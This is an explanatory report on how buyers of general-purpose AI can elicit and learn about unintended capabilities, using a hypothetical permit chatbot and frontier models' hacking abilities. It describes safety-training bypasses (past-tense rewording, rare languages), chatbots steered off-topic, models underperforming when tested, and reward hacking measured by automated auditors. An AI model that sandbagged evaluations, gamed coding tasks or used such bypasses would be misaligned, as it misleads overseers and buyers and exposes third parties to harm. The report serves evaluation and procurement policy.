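# Eliciting and disclosing unintended capabilities of general-purpose AI at procurement time

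## What a buyer can and cannot know about a general-purpose system

A general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot or software agent that runs on a large language model, can perform many kinds of task, including some that nobody listed when it was built or put on sale. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) observes that public agencies in the United States buy most of their AI from private firms instead of building it. An agency that buys such a system for one job also gets everything else it can do. Most of these extra abilities are harmless and some are useful, but a few, such as finding flaws in software or piecing together private facts from public records, may matter a great deal to the buyer or to other people. Procurement, the formal process of choosing and contracting for purchases, is one of the few moments when an outsider can ask about such abilities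 and withhold payment until they get an answer. How useful that answer is depends on who knows what about the system and how much anyone can know.

### The permit assistant

A hypothetical city's buildings department answers the same questions every day, such as whether a fence needs a permit, which form to use and how long the wait is. The city decides to buy an assistant that will answer them on its website. The seller is a small firm that makes software for local government. It rents access to a language model trained by a large AI company, writes instructions about permits, connects the model to the building code and the city's permit records, and adds a chat window. The AI company is the developer, the software firm is the integrator and the city is the buyer. Only the integrator and the city sign the contract.

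Real cities have made similar purchases. *Mount Vernon launches AI tool to connect residents, businesses to Buildings Department* (Nash, 2025) describes an assistant for permit and zoning questions that runs on a platform supplied by OpenGov. Portland piloted a chatbot that helps people book the right kind of permit appointment, according to the City of Portland's *One conversation at a time*.

The assistant's stated purpose, the use for which the seller offers it and the city orders it, is to answer permit questions. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) recounts how European lawmakers built the Act around a related legal idea, intended purpose, and then had to fit in models that had none. An unintended capability is anything the system can do outside the stated purpose, whether or not the developer knows of it. Programming would therefore be an unintended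 capability of the city's assistant, even if the developer spent a fortune on making the model good at it, because the city did not order the assistant for that use.

A buyer who wants only a permit assistant will probably get a general-purpose system anyway. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that in March 2026 people discovered that the ordering chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle could also write Python code. CX Foundation (2026) reports that users had also got Amazon's shopping assistant to do things outside its purpose. For a restaurant, the result is mostly embarrassment and a computing bill. The permit assistant could do more harm because the integrator connected it to records. If it can look up one application, it can perhaps look up ten thousand and list the houses that stand empty during renovation. If the integrator also lets it send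 e-mail or change entries in the permit database, its mistakes and misuse will no longer be limited to text.

### Ability, tendency and safeguard

A demonstration mostly shows what a system tends to do, which is separate from what it can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to write, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions", and propensities as how it tends to behave. Suppose a city official asks the permit assistant for a list of empty houses and it declines. The official has learned how the assistant responded to that wording on that day, but not whether it could compile the list.

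Many refusals come from safeguards that developers add on purpose. A safeguard here means training or filtering that makes a system refuse certain uses without removing the underlying ability. Refusal training changes which requests the model complies with, while a filter outside the model blocks certain inputs or outputs. The model keeps the knowledge and skill needed to answer, so rewording a request can get around the refusal. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense, and others in which using a language uncommon in the training data was enough.

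Some protective measures target the ability itself. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the ability never forms. Bengio and colleagues report that this has worked for some biological knowledge, though with filtering errors and difficulties of scale. "Unlearning" methods try to suppress an ability after training, but current versions can fail under pressure or damage other skills. A seller who has tested only refusals can promise a buyer that the system will not do something, but not that it cannot.

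The integrator also restricts the permit assistant by instructing it to stick to permits. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well models follow such instructions. They set up 20 models as single-purpose assistants, told each what it should and should not answer, and then asked ordinary exam questions unrelated to the job. In English, Llama-3.3 (70B) failed to refuse about 30% of these, Gemma-3 (27B) about 6% and Qwen-3 (235B) under 1%. When the same questions were made to look on-topic, the three models failed to refuse 96%, 82% and 71%. Mistral (24B) failed to refuse only about 24%, but it also refused more than a quarter of the legitimate questions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates will be out of date. The trade-off is harder to avoid, because a city that wants its assistant to refuse more off-topic requests risks having it refuse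 more of residents' legitimate questions too.

### Why nobody can write the full list

No seller can attach a complete list of abilities to the bid, partly because people can use a general-purpose system for so many tasks. Bengio and colleagues call a setting open-ended when developers cannot anticipate and test every way people might use the system, and a chat window that accepts any sentence is about as open-ended as a product gets. On a smaller scale, Lei and colleagues judged the space of off-topic questions too large to test in full, so they sampled it.

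A general-purpose system may be able to do things its developer did not train it to do. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) adopts a definition of a general-purpose system that covers tasks "for which it was not intentionally and specifically trained". Some abilities emerge during training and surprise even people who know the whole set-up, though it is disputed how unpredictable these abilities are. The profile cites work suggesting that researchers could have seen some of them partly formed in smaller models by using other measures. If so, some abilities that seem unforeseeable have only gone unmeasured, and a developer who looked earlier would have found them.

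The other reason, reflected in the phrase "in specific conditions", is that a model's abilities depend on its set-up. The same model can do more with a better prompt, more computing time per answer, or additional software around it (which engineers call scaffolding). A calculator makes it better at arithmetic. A tool for searching permit records gives it an ability that no test of the model alone could have shown, because the ability requires both the model and the tool. Further training and new versions also change what the model can do. Testers therefore have to work to get a system to show the most it can do, which they call elicitation, and their results hold only for the set-up they tried.

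A seller can still tell the city which abilities it has found, under what conditions it looked, and which areas it did not search. A buyer should read this as a report of a search that may have missed some abilities.

### What the seller knows, and what a duty to disclose can reach

Laws and contract clauses that oblige sellers to disclose act on the seller's knowledge. It helps to sort unintended capabilities the same way.

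| State of the seller's knowledge | In the permit assistant | What a duty to disclose does, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Known and disclosed | The bid mentions that the assistant also writes code | Keeps the practice going |
| Known and withheld | The integrator has seen it compile lists of empty houses and leaves this out | Reaches it, if the seller takes the duty seriously |
| Unknown but findable by testing | Nobody at the integrator has tried; an afternoon's test would have shown it | Does not reach it until someone has to test |
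| Not findable at the time of sale | The ability depends on a prompting trick nobody has invented or a model version that does not exist yet | Does not reach it; only notice after the sale can |

A bare duty to disclose, then, is mainly useful for things the seller knows and would rather keep quiet. Even there it has trouble, because the city cannot tell whether a silent seller has nothing to report or is hiding something. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, an economic analysis of sellers with private information, explains why. If every seller were known to hold the facts, buyers could treat silence as bad news. Once some sellers have nothing to report, a seller with bad enough news can stay silent and pass for one of them. In the permit case, an honest integrator who never looked would write "we are not aware of any such capability", and so would a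 dishonest one who knew of one.

A duty to disclose can also lead sellers to test less. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that can choose how much to learn about their products. For any given stock of knowledge, compulsory disclosure serves consumers better. But firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep unfavourable results to themselves, and this effect may be large enough to make the voluntary rule better overall. Applied to AI, the model implies that a duty to disclose with no duty to test would move some abilities from "known and withheld" to "unknown but findable", which would help buyers little. The result depends on liability. In the working-paper version, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) find that the two rules have the same outcome when firms are strictly liable, meaning that they pay for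 harm whether or not they were careless. This theory covers product risks in general and omits AI developers' certain motive to discover impressive abilities and sell them. It is still a good reason to ask whether a disclosure rule would lead anyone to test for unintended abilities.

The table does not show that "the seller" is the integrator, while the developer usually knows the most about the system. The integrator signs the contract but may not know what the developer has tested and written up internally. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed sellers who build on other companies' models, and these sellers often said they were unable, rather than unwilling, to disclose what the agencies asked for. A disclosure duty that binds only the signatory therefore does not reach information the developer has not shared with it.

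### Who holds what at each stage of a purchase

The city begins with market research, where it learns what products are for. The City of Boston's *Permitting Plan Review AI Request for Information* asked suppliers about tools that could speed up permitting, how these would fit the city's software, and how the suppliers charge. The Florida League of Cities' *Buyers Guide AI Tools for Building Permitting* (2026) describes tools by their core features and notes where in Florida each is in use. This research is sensible, but it covers only the tools' stated purpose. The developer, meanwhile, has the results of its own tests of the model. It may have published some of them in a system card, the report that accompanies a model and describes its tests, abilities and risks, but a city comparing permit tools has little reason to look for one.

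In the solicitation, the next stage, the city publishes its requirements and puts questions to bidders. The integrator then gives the city information on the topics it thought to ask about. Kuehnert and colleagues found that sellers who fill in such questionnaires explain the intended use fairly well but their testing poorly. If the city asked about abilities outside the stated purpose, the integrator would at least have to write "we have not tested for this" or ask the developer.

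Testing is the city's one chance to learn something that no seller has told it, but cities tend to test only whether the tool does the job. When Seattle looked at CivCheck, a tool that checks permit applications, Missoula Current's *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* reported about 50% fewer days for intake review and 35% fewer rounds of correction. Those are the right figures for deciding whether to buy the tool, but they don't measure what else it can do. An official could spend a day asking the permit assistant for code, bulk lists and other people's files. That would reveal capabilities that are easy to elicit. Finding the harder ones takes skills most cities lack, and some models perform below their ability when tested.

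The developer's published scores do not supply the missing information, because the integrator has changed the product since. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. An integrator that wants a friendly permit assistant might use this kind of training.

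When the parties sign the contract, knowledge of the system is split among three of them. The developer knows the model, including what went wrong while building it, but may never have heard of the city. The integrator knows the instructions and the connected tools. The city knows what is in its permit records and who might want to abuse them. The list of empty houses results from the model, the tools and the records in combination, and no party knows enough to foresee it with confidence. Barrett and colleagues propose that each firm in the chain take on the risk assessments for which it has the information or the means, or substantially more of them than the other firms. They also want developers to consider, before release, the tools that firms downstream can be expected to attach. This division of labour is fair if the firms pass their findings down the chain. The city can insist on this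 in the contract, but it has less bargaining power once it has signed.

The system the city tested gradually changes as the developer replaces the model, the integrator adds features, or the city finds new uses for it. The City of Miami (2026) announced that its code-compliance chatbot can later take on enhancements across other city services. Many such changes never come before a procurement officer. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of AI systems that outside vendors control, notes that subscriptions and small purchases can bring AI features into existing public systems without triggering a review. The developer and the integrator know when they change something, but the city may not find out unless the contract requires them to disclose it or a resident complains.

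Approaches to eliciting and disclosing unintended capabilities can be compared by asking who looked for the capability, what prompted disclosure (a rule, a test result, an accident or someone's conscience), who was told, and what was missed. The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* describes a case in which a user got a chatbot on the website of the clothing company Gap to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra, an integrator, had supplied the software behind the chatbot. The person who looked for the capability was the user, whom the article calls a "bad actor". The incident prompted the disclosure, and Sierra apologized to Gap afterward. Before then, everyone had apparently missed how easily a customer could lead the chatbot off the subject of clothes.

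## Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking ability

Gap learned what its chatbot could do from a member of the public, but in spring 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a far more dangerous ability through its own testing, in a model it had not yet put on sale. Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that turned out to be very good at breaking into software. It could find vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use, and write exploits, which are working programs that use them. Many of the flaws it found were zero-days, meaning the software's maintainers did not know about them.

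### How Anthropic found out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early results during training pointed to very strong general abilities. The company therefore held, for the first time, a 24-hour internal review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on February 24, and later testing made the jump in hacking ability clear.

Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on most of the tests Anthropic had used to track hacking ability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, explain that a small team therefore spent several weeks trying it on real software. Looking for unknown flaws also ruled out memorised answers, since those flaws could not have been in the training data. The team put a program on an isolated computer, asked the model in a paragraph to find a vulnerability,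 and left it to work. The model reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total.

Eliciting these capabilities took little skill. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

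On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not put the model on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partner organisations that received it, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and limited the partners to cybersecurity work, which made the unintended capability the stated purpose of their access. It monitored their use for misuse but did not block requests, so that defenders could work freely.

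Anthropic notes in the system card that its safety policy did not require any of this. Another developer with the same test results could have sold the model to anyone.

### What the tests measured

In one test, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The test used crashes from earlier work with Mozilla, in which Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox 147 browser. Anthropic gave each model five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes and counted how often it gained full control of the program. The test left out the browser's outer layer of protection, so a success would not have been enough to take over somebody's computer. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, but it still did better than its predecessors when Anthropic removed them.

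The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own trials. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. On separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time. However, the simulated network had no human defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It also failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial site. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but could not tell from these tests whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

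Academic researchers soon produced harder tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Bugcrowd, and ExploitGym, from a group of universities including Berkeley. Anthropic ran its own models on both tests, and the makers of ExploitBench checked the records.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
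|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Exploits for Firefox 147 | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
| AISI's network attack: average steps completed | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| AISI's network attack: runs finished | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| ExploitBench: full control of a browser component | 0 of 41 flaws | 21 of 41 flaws |
| ExploitGym: exploits using the intended flaw | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |

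The size of Mythos Preview's improvement depends heavily on what the tester measures. The model was moderately better at reproducing flaws and getting partway through an attack, but enormously better at completing one.

### Hacking as a by-product of coding skill

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not "explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, and that they followed from general gains in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. They add that the same gains made the model better at repairing flaws. This explanation is plausible, because a programmer who can work out why a large program crashes has already done much of an attacker's work. But outsiders cannot check it, because Anthropic describes its training data only in broad terms. The word "explicitly" also leaves open the possibility that the general training data included security material.

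Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has come closer to an experiment. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. According to the company's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), hacking ability had risen steadily as Moonshot expanded the later stages of training. The company traced the rise to security content in the general data and security tasks among the training exercises. It removed both from the version it meant to publish and kept the ordinary coding tasks. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot did not want a freely available model to extend the limits of AI hacking ability.

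The company then tested the effect by having the model write exploits for recently published flaws in real software, with the software's defences switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with the hacking material left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Removing the hacking material therefore offset less than 10 points of a 57-point gain over Kimi K3.

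This suggests that most of the improvement came from general skill, and that a developer who wants an excellent coding assistant will also get a capable hacker. But Moonshot's result, which comes from its own test, does not prove this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with far more late-stage training, so the cuts did not affect whatever K3 had already learned about security. A small drop near the top of a scale can also hide a larger change, and here the share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%.

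Outside testers have since found that much of the ability remains. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Kimi with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June as the successor to Mythos Preview. The two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, although neither finished the hardest one.

Maier writes that nobody trained Kimi to hack on purpose, but Moonshot found security tasks among its own training exercises. A seller can sincerely deny having trained a model to hack even if the training included a good deal of relevant practice, so a buyer would learn more by asking what the training contained.

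### Whether anyone could have forecast the jump

Researchers have argued for years about whether such jumps are predictable. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored close to zero up to a certain size and then improved sharply. They argued that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the improvement.

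Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps were artefacts of how researchers scored the models. If a test gives credit only when every part of an answer is right, steady progress on the parts looks like a sudden leap. A model that gets each of a task's *n* steps right with probability *p*, independently, finishes the whole task with probability *p*ⁿ. On a 32-step task, it finishes about 3% of the time if it is 90% reliable at each step, 27% if it is 96% reliable, and 72% if it is 99% reliable.

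AISI's network attack also has 32 steps, and its results roughly fit this pattern, although the steps of a real attack are not independent. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the average number of completed steps rose by about a third, while finished runs went from none to three in ten. Before Mythos Preview, progress was visible in the average but not in the number of finished attacks, which was still zero. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar test, on which every publicly evaluated model scored 0% at the end of 2025 but some began to succeed within a few months.

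The jump can still be harmful, because the victim of an attack cares mostly about whether it succeeds. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is most useful to developers, who should track partial progress if they want warning of such a jump.

Later work on prediction gives mixed results. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that the length of task the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had grown fairly steadily since 2019, doubling about every seven months. For individual tasks, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho found in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) that simple trends fitted the data closely in only 39% of the cases they reviewed.

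Cheng and colleagues measured how much money models could steal, in simulation, from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The amount stolen doubled every 1.1 months among Anthropic's earlier models and every 0.7 months from Claude Opus 4.5 on. A forecast based on the earlier trend would have predicted large gains but still been too low. The updated test covers only twelve contracts, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

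Anthropic also combines many tests into a single index of general ability, which began rising faster with Mythos Preview, though how much faster depended on the data and method. The company attributes the gain to particular advances by its human researchers, which outsiders could not have known about. A buyer in 2025 could have used a trend line to predict that models would get much better at hacking, but finding out which release would first write reliable exploits for a browser required testing the models.

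### The suspicion of advertising

A developer benefits from announcing that its product is too dangerous to sell, because the announcement implies that the firm is ahead of its rivals and makes access to the product a privilege. It may also help the case for rules against competitors who give their models away. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* accuses a few leading laboratories of presenting open models as the threat and their own guarded models as the defence. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes a debate over whether Anthropic was hyping a fairly normal advance.

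There was reason to be suspicious of the evidence at launch. Over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic withheld their details, and Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some claims hard to verify. They published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that they could later prove they already had those findings in April. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, but Anthropic was paying the contractors.

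Organizations outside Anthropic provided better evidence. Mozilla reported that early access to Mythos Preview had helped it identify 271 vulnerabilities before it released Firefox 150. Mozilla was working with Anthropic, but a browser maker has little reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own product. AISI, which does not sell products, confirmed a large improvement in multi-step attacks, but found that performance on isolated puzzles only continued earlier progress.

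The ability was therefore real, but the sceptics have a better case for doubting that it was unique. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, also for a small group of companies. AISI later said that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps it had seen in the ability to carry out long attacks. If hacking ability follows from general progress, one would expect competitors to reach this point at around the same time, and these two did so in the same spring.

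### What a buyer of a coding assistant could have learned

A company considering a coding assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 could have learned a good deal about the model. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported on March 6 that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic also wrote that month that the model was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This statement was accurate for the product on sale, and a seller who repeated it in a bid would have been honest.

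By March 6, however, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for ten days. The company learned how large the jump was over the following weeks, and some partners got access before the announcement. Ordinary customers heard nothing official until April 7, six weeks after internal use began. That delay matters to a buyer who subscribes for a year or more, because the product's underlying model may change several times before the contract ends.

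From April, the buyer could read far more than usual because Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its first for a model it was not selling generally. But the card was long and technical, and it described a different model from the one in the assistant.

Testing the assistant would not have settled the matter either. Anthropic planned for its generally available models with strong hacking skills to block plainly malicious requests and, in many or most cases, requests for exploits. A customer who asked such a model for an exploit would probably see only a refusal. By October 2026 Anthropic was offering approved security professionals three levels of access with looser blocking, so what a customer could get from the same model depended partly on their level of access.

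In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. Moonshot released its weights in November. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, and AISI warns that whoever runs one can remove its safeguards. An integrator could build the permit assistant on Kimi K3.1 Pro for ordinary reasons, such as its coding skill or because the integrator wants to run it on its own machines. The city would then have one of the strongest openly available hacking models connected to its permit records, and it would have no reason to suspect this if the bid described only permit questions.

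## How testers draw out what a system can do

If the city suspected that its permit assistant could do more than answer permit questions, it would probably begin by asking the assistant for something else, such as a list of houses that stand empty during renovation. A good list would confirm the suspicion. If the assistant refused or produced a bad list, the tester would have to keep changing the request and the set-up until more effort stopped improving the results. This kind of elicitation can take from an afternoon to several months.

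### The methods, from cheap to expensive

The tester first chooses tasks. This choice limits what testing can find, because no later method will reveal an ability that nobody has thought to try. Each task also needs a way to tell success from failure. For the list of empty houses, an official could visit fifty addresses and check the assistant's answers.

Next, the tester varies the prompt. If the assistant declines to list empty houses, the tester might ask which current permits cover a whole-house renovation, and then which of those owners have given a postal address elsewhere. The tester can also ask the model to reason step by step, or put worked examples before the question, such as three permit files, each with a note on whether the house was occupied and how one could tell.

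Changes as small as these used to make a large difference. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published results and converted them to a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times as much training computation a model would have needed to reach the same score without the change. Without any further training, worked examples had a gain of more than 26 on one language test, though less on others, and step-by-step reasoning had a gain of more than 9 on many tests.

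The tester can then add tools and scaffolding. A short program could feed permit files to the model one at a time, store its conclusions and send doubtful cases back for a second look. Davidson and colleagues review a case in which researchers taught a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then did better on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates than a model that had taken about 20 times as much computation to train.

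Repeating attempts helps because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The tester can count a success if any attempt works, or have another program pick the best answer. Choosing among 100 candidate answers to mathematics problems produced a gain of more than 26, but made each answer about 200 times as expensive. Counting any success can overstate what a model can do if nobody could pick the right answer from the rest. Hackers seldom have this problem, since they can run an exploit and see whether it works.

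Testers can also allow more computation per answer, so that the model can reason for longer, use its tools more often and revise its work. They measure this computation in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.

Fine-tuning, the most demanding method, continues the model's training on examples of the task. It can bring out abilities that prompts miss, and in most of the cases in the review it added less than 1% to the original training cost. The results are harder to interpret, because training on enough examples may teach the model a skill instead of revealing one. If the model succeeds after a few dozen examples, that suggests it already had most of the ability.

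The 2023 figures are out of date because developers have since built several of the techniques into their products, and current models often reason step by step without being prompted. Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments of their own, many of their numbers are minimums, and each applies to a particular test. Their finding that people other than the developer can cheaply extend what a finished model does still holds.

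### What a buyer can try

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) describes three levels of access for outside testers. With black-box access, testers send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internals and fine-tune it on their own data. White-box access gives them full access to the internals.

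A buyer usually has less access than even black-box testers, who may be allowed to switch off the filters or use a version of the model without refusal training. The buyer has only the commercial product. Its safeguards can hide what the model can do, and its usage limits can prevent a tester from making enough attempts to learn much.

| Method | Access it needs | Whether a buyer usually has it |
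|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks and varying prompts | Ordinary use | Yes |
| Worked examples | Ordinary use, with room for long messages | Usually |
| Tools and scaffolding | A programming interface to the model | The integrator has it; the buyer would have to rent the same model separately |
| Repeated attempts | Ordinary use in bulk | Only up to the usage limit |
| More computation per answer | Control over the model's settings | Seldom in a finished product |
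| Fine-tuning | A fine-tuning service from the developer, or the model's weights | Rarely, unless the model is open-weight |
| Testing without safeguards | A special version from the developer, or the weights | Almost never, unless the model is open-weight |

Some developers do sell fine-tuning to customers. Charnock and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on Microsoft's cloud service. A city could in principle buy that service, but it would first have to know which model its assistant runs on. The fine-tuned copy would also lack the integrator's instructions and the connection to the permit records. If the model is open-weight, the city can get access to it but still needs the hardware and skill to fine-tune it.

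Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* that most organisations adopting generative AI lack the expertise, people and time for rigorous testing. Professional testers are also short of time. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 working days for most models. They write that testers given up to three weeks can usually find only the obvious vulnerabilities, because they have no time to build new tests or rerun those that broke.

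For most cities, the practical course is to have the integrator do the testing that needs a programming interface, and to ask how the tests were done. A buyer with enough bargaining power can also write a right to test into the contract, as the US government has sought to do.

### The size of the elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a system did in a test and what it can do when testers apply more effort or skill. Researchers can't measure the whole gap because nobody knows the most a system can do. They can only compare the results of a modest effort with those of a larger one, which gives a minimum size for the gap.

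In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at AISI, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between spring 2025 and spring 2026. They gave the models much larger token budgets than published tests usually allow, had them summarise their earlier work when the context window filled up, and let them submit answers repeatedly. In half of the runs, the team told the model whether each answer was right, and in the rest it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The team ran each task five times under each condition, and in a separate analysis split the same total budget among ten shorter runs.

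| Test | Usual token budget and the study's | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmitting | Gain from ten short runs over one long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million; 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000; 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million; 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
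| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million; 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000; 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The gains are in points out of 100, averaged over the models. They overlap, so they do not add up to one total.

A tester who tried only one of these methods could easily conclude that a model had reached its limit. On the medical test, raising the budget to hundreds of times the usual amount changed the results almost not at all, but ten separate runs produced a good answer far more often than one. The pattern was nearly the opposite in mathematics. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath when the team split their budget, because the problems needed one long effort.

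Feedback also made a difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 when it did not. Someone using a model to attack software gets this feedback automatically, because each attempt either works or fails. A test that allows one submission and gives no feedback may therefore reflect an office worker's experience fairly well but underestimate what an attacker could achieve.

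McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's earlier results on hacking. On a set of 71 puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models tended to make better use of large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A budget that was adequate for testing last year's model may therefore be too small to show what this year's can do, and a seller who keeps the same test so that results stay comparable may understate newer models' abilities by a growing amount without noticing.

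These figures probably understate the gap in one respect and overstate it in another. The team used the same simple scaffolding throughout and did no fine-tuning, so a determined specialist would get more. But the team also credited each model with its best submission. When it counted only the first or last submission, as a user without an answer key might have to, scores fell on most of the tests. The mathematics result rests on only twelve problems, and the gains there varied widely between models.

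### Searching for abilities nobody has named

Every method so far starts from a task that somebody has already thought of, but a buyer worried about unintended capabilities cannot list all the tasks to test. One response is to have a model generate them. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) used one language model, the "scientist", to explore another, the "subject".

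The scientist begins with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round it receives a random sample of the archive and writes a new kind of task as a small program, with instructions and a way of scoring the answer. It checks how easily the subject completes the task and adjusts the difficulty. The scientist discards the task if it is too similar to one in the archive. Otherwise the subject attempts it several times. The system records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails, and adds the task to the archive for later rounds.

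Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o both devise tasks and attempt them. Over 5,000 rounds, it produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at about ten cents a task. In two tests that no one had asked for, GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

Lu and colleagues checked the results by surveying people, who judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scoring mostly agreed with the human verdicts (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it erred somewhat in the subject's favour and was less reliable on tasks people found very difficult. This weakness matters because a surprising ability is likely to be one that most people find hard to judge.

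The search was also unfinished after 5,000 rounds, when about a fifth of the proposals were still new. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet served as scientist, with GPT-4o still the subject, it came up with 2,873 tasks, including many kinds that GPT-4o had not proposed, such as inventing a language for creatures that navigate by echo. The results therefore depend a good deal on which model does the searching. The experiments also used single text questions, so they would not have shown what a model can do with a database of permits and an hour to work. Today's models would be better scientists, but as subjects they also have more capabilities to find.

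Automated auditing is a related method for testing how a model tends to behave. In Petri, a widely used tool, an auditor model invents a scenario, simulates the user and the environment, and tries to provoke a certain behaviour in the target model. A judge model then scores the transcript. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving the auditor background material changes the result. They found a consistent effect on one of three behaviours, reward hacking, which in their set-up meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks.

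Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average score, on a scale from 1 to 10, from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of auditor and target, and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. Giving the auditor records of the target's behaviour on a related test raised the score for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. But those records came with a summary of the test, and the summary alone produced most of the increase. When the experimenters described reward hacking in different words, the records no longer made a difference.

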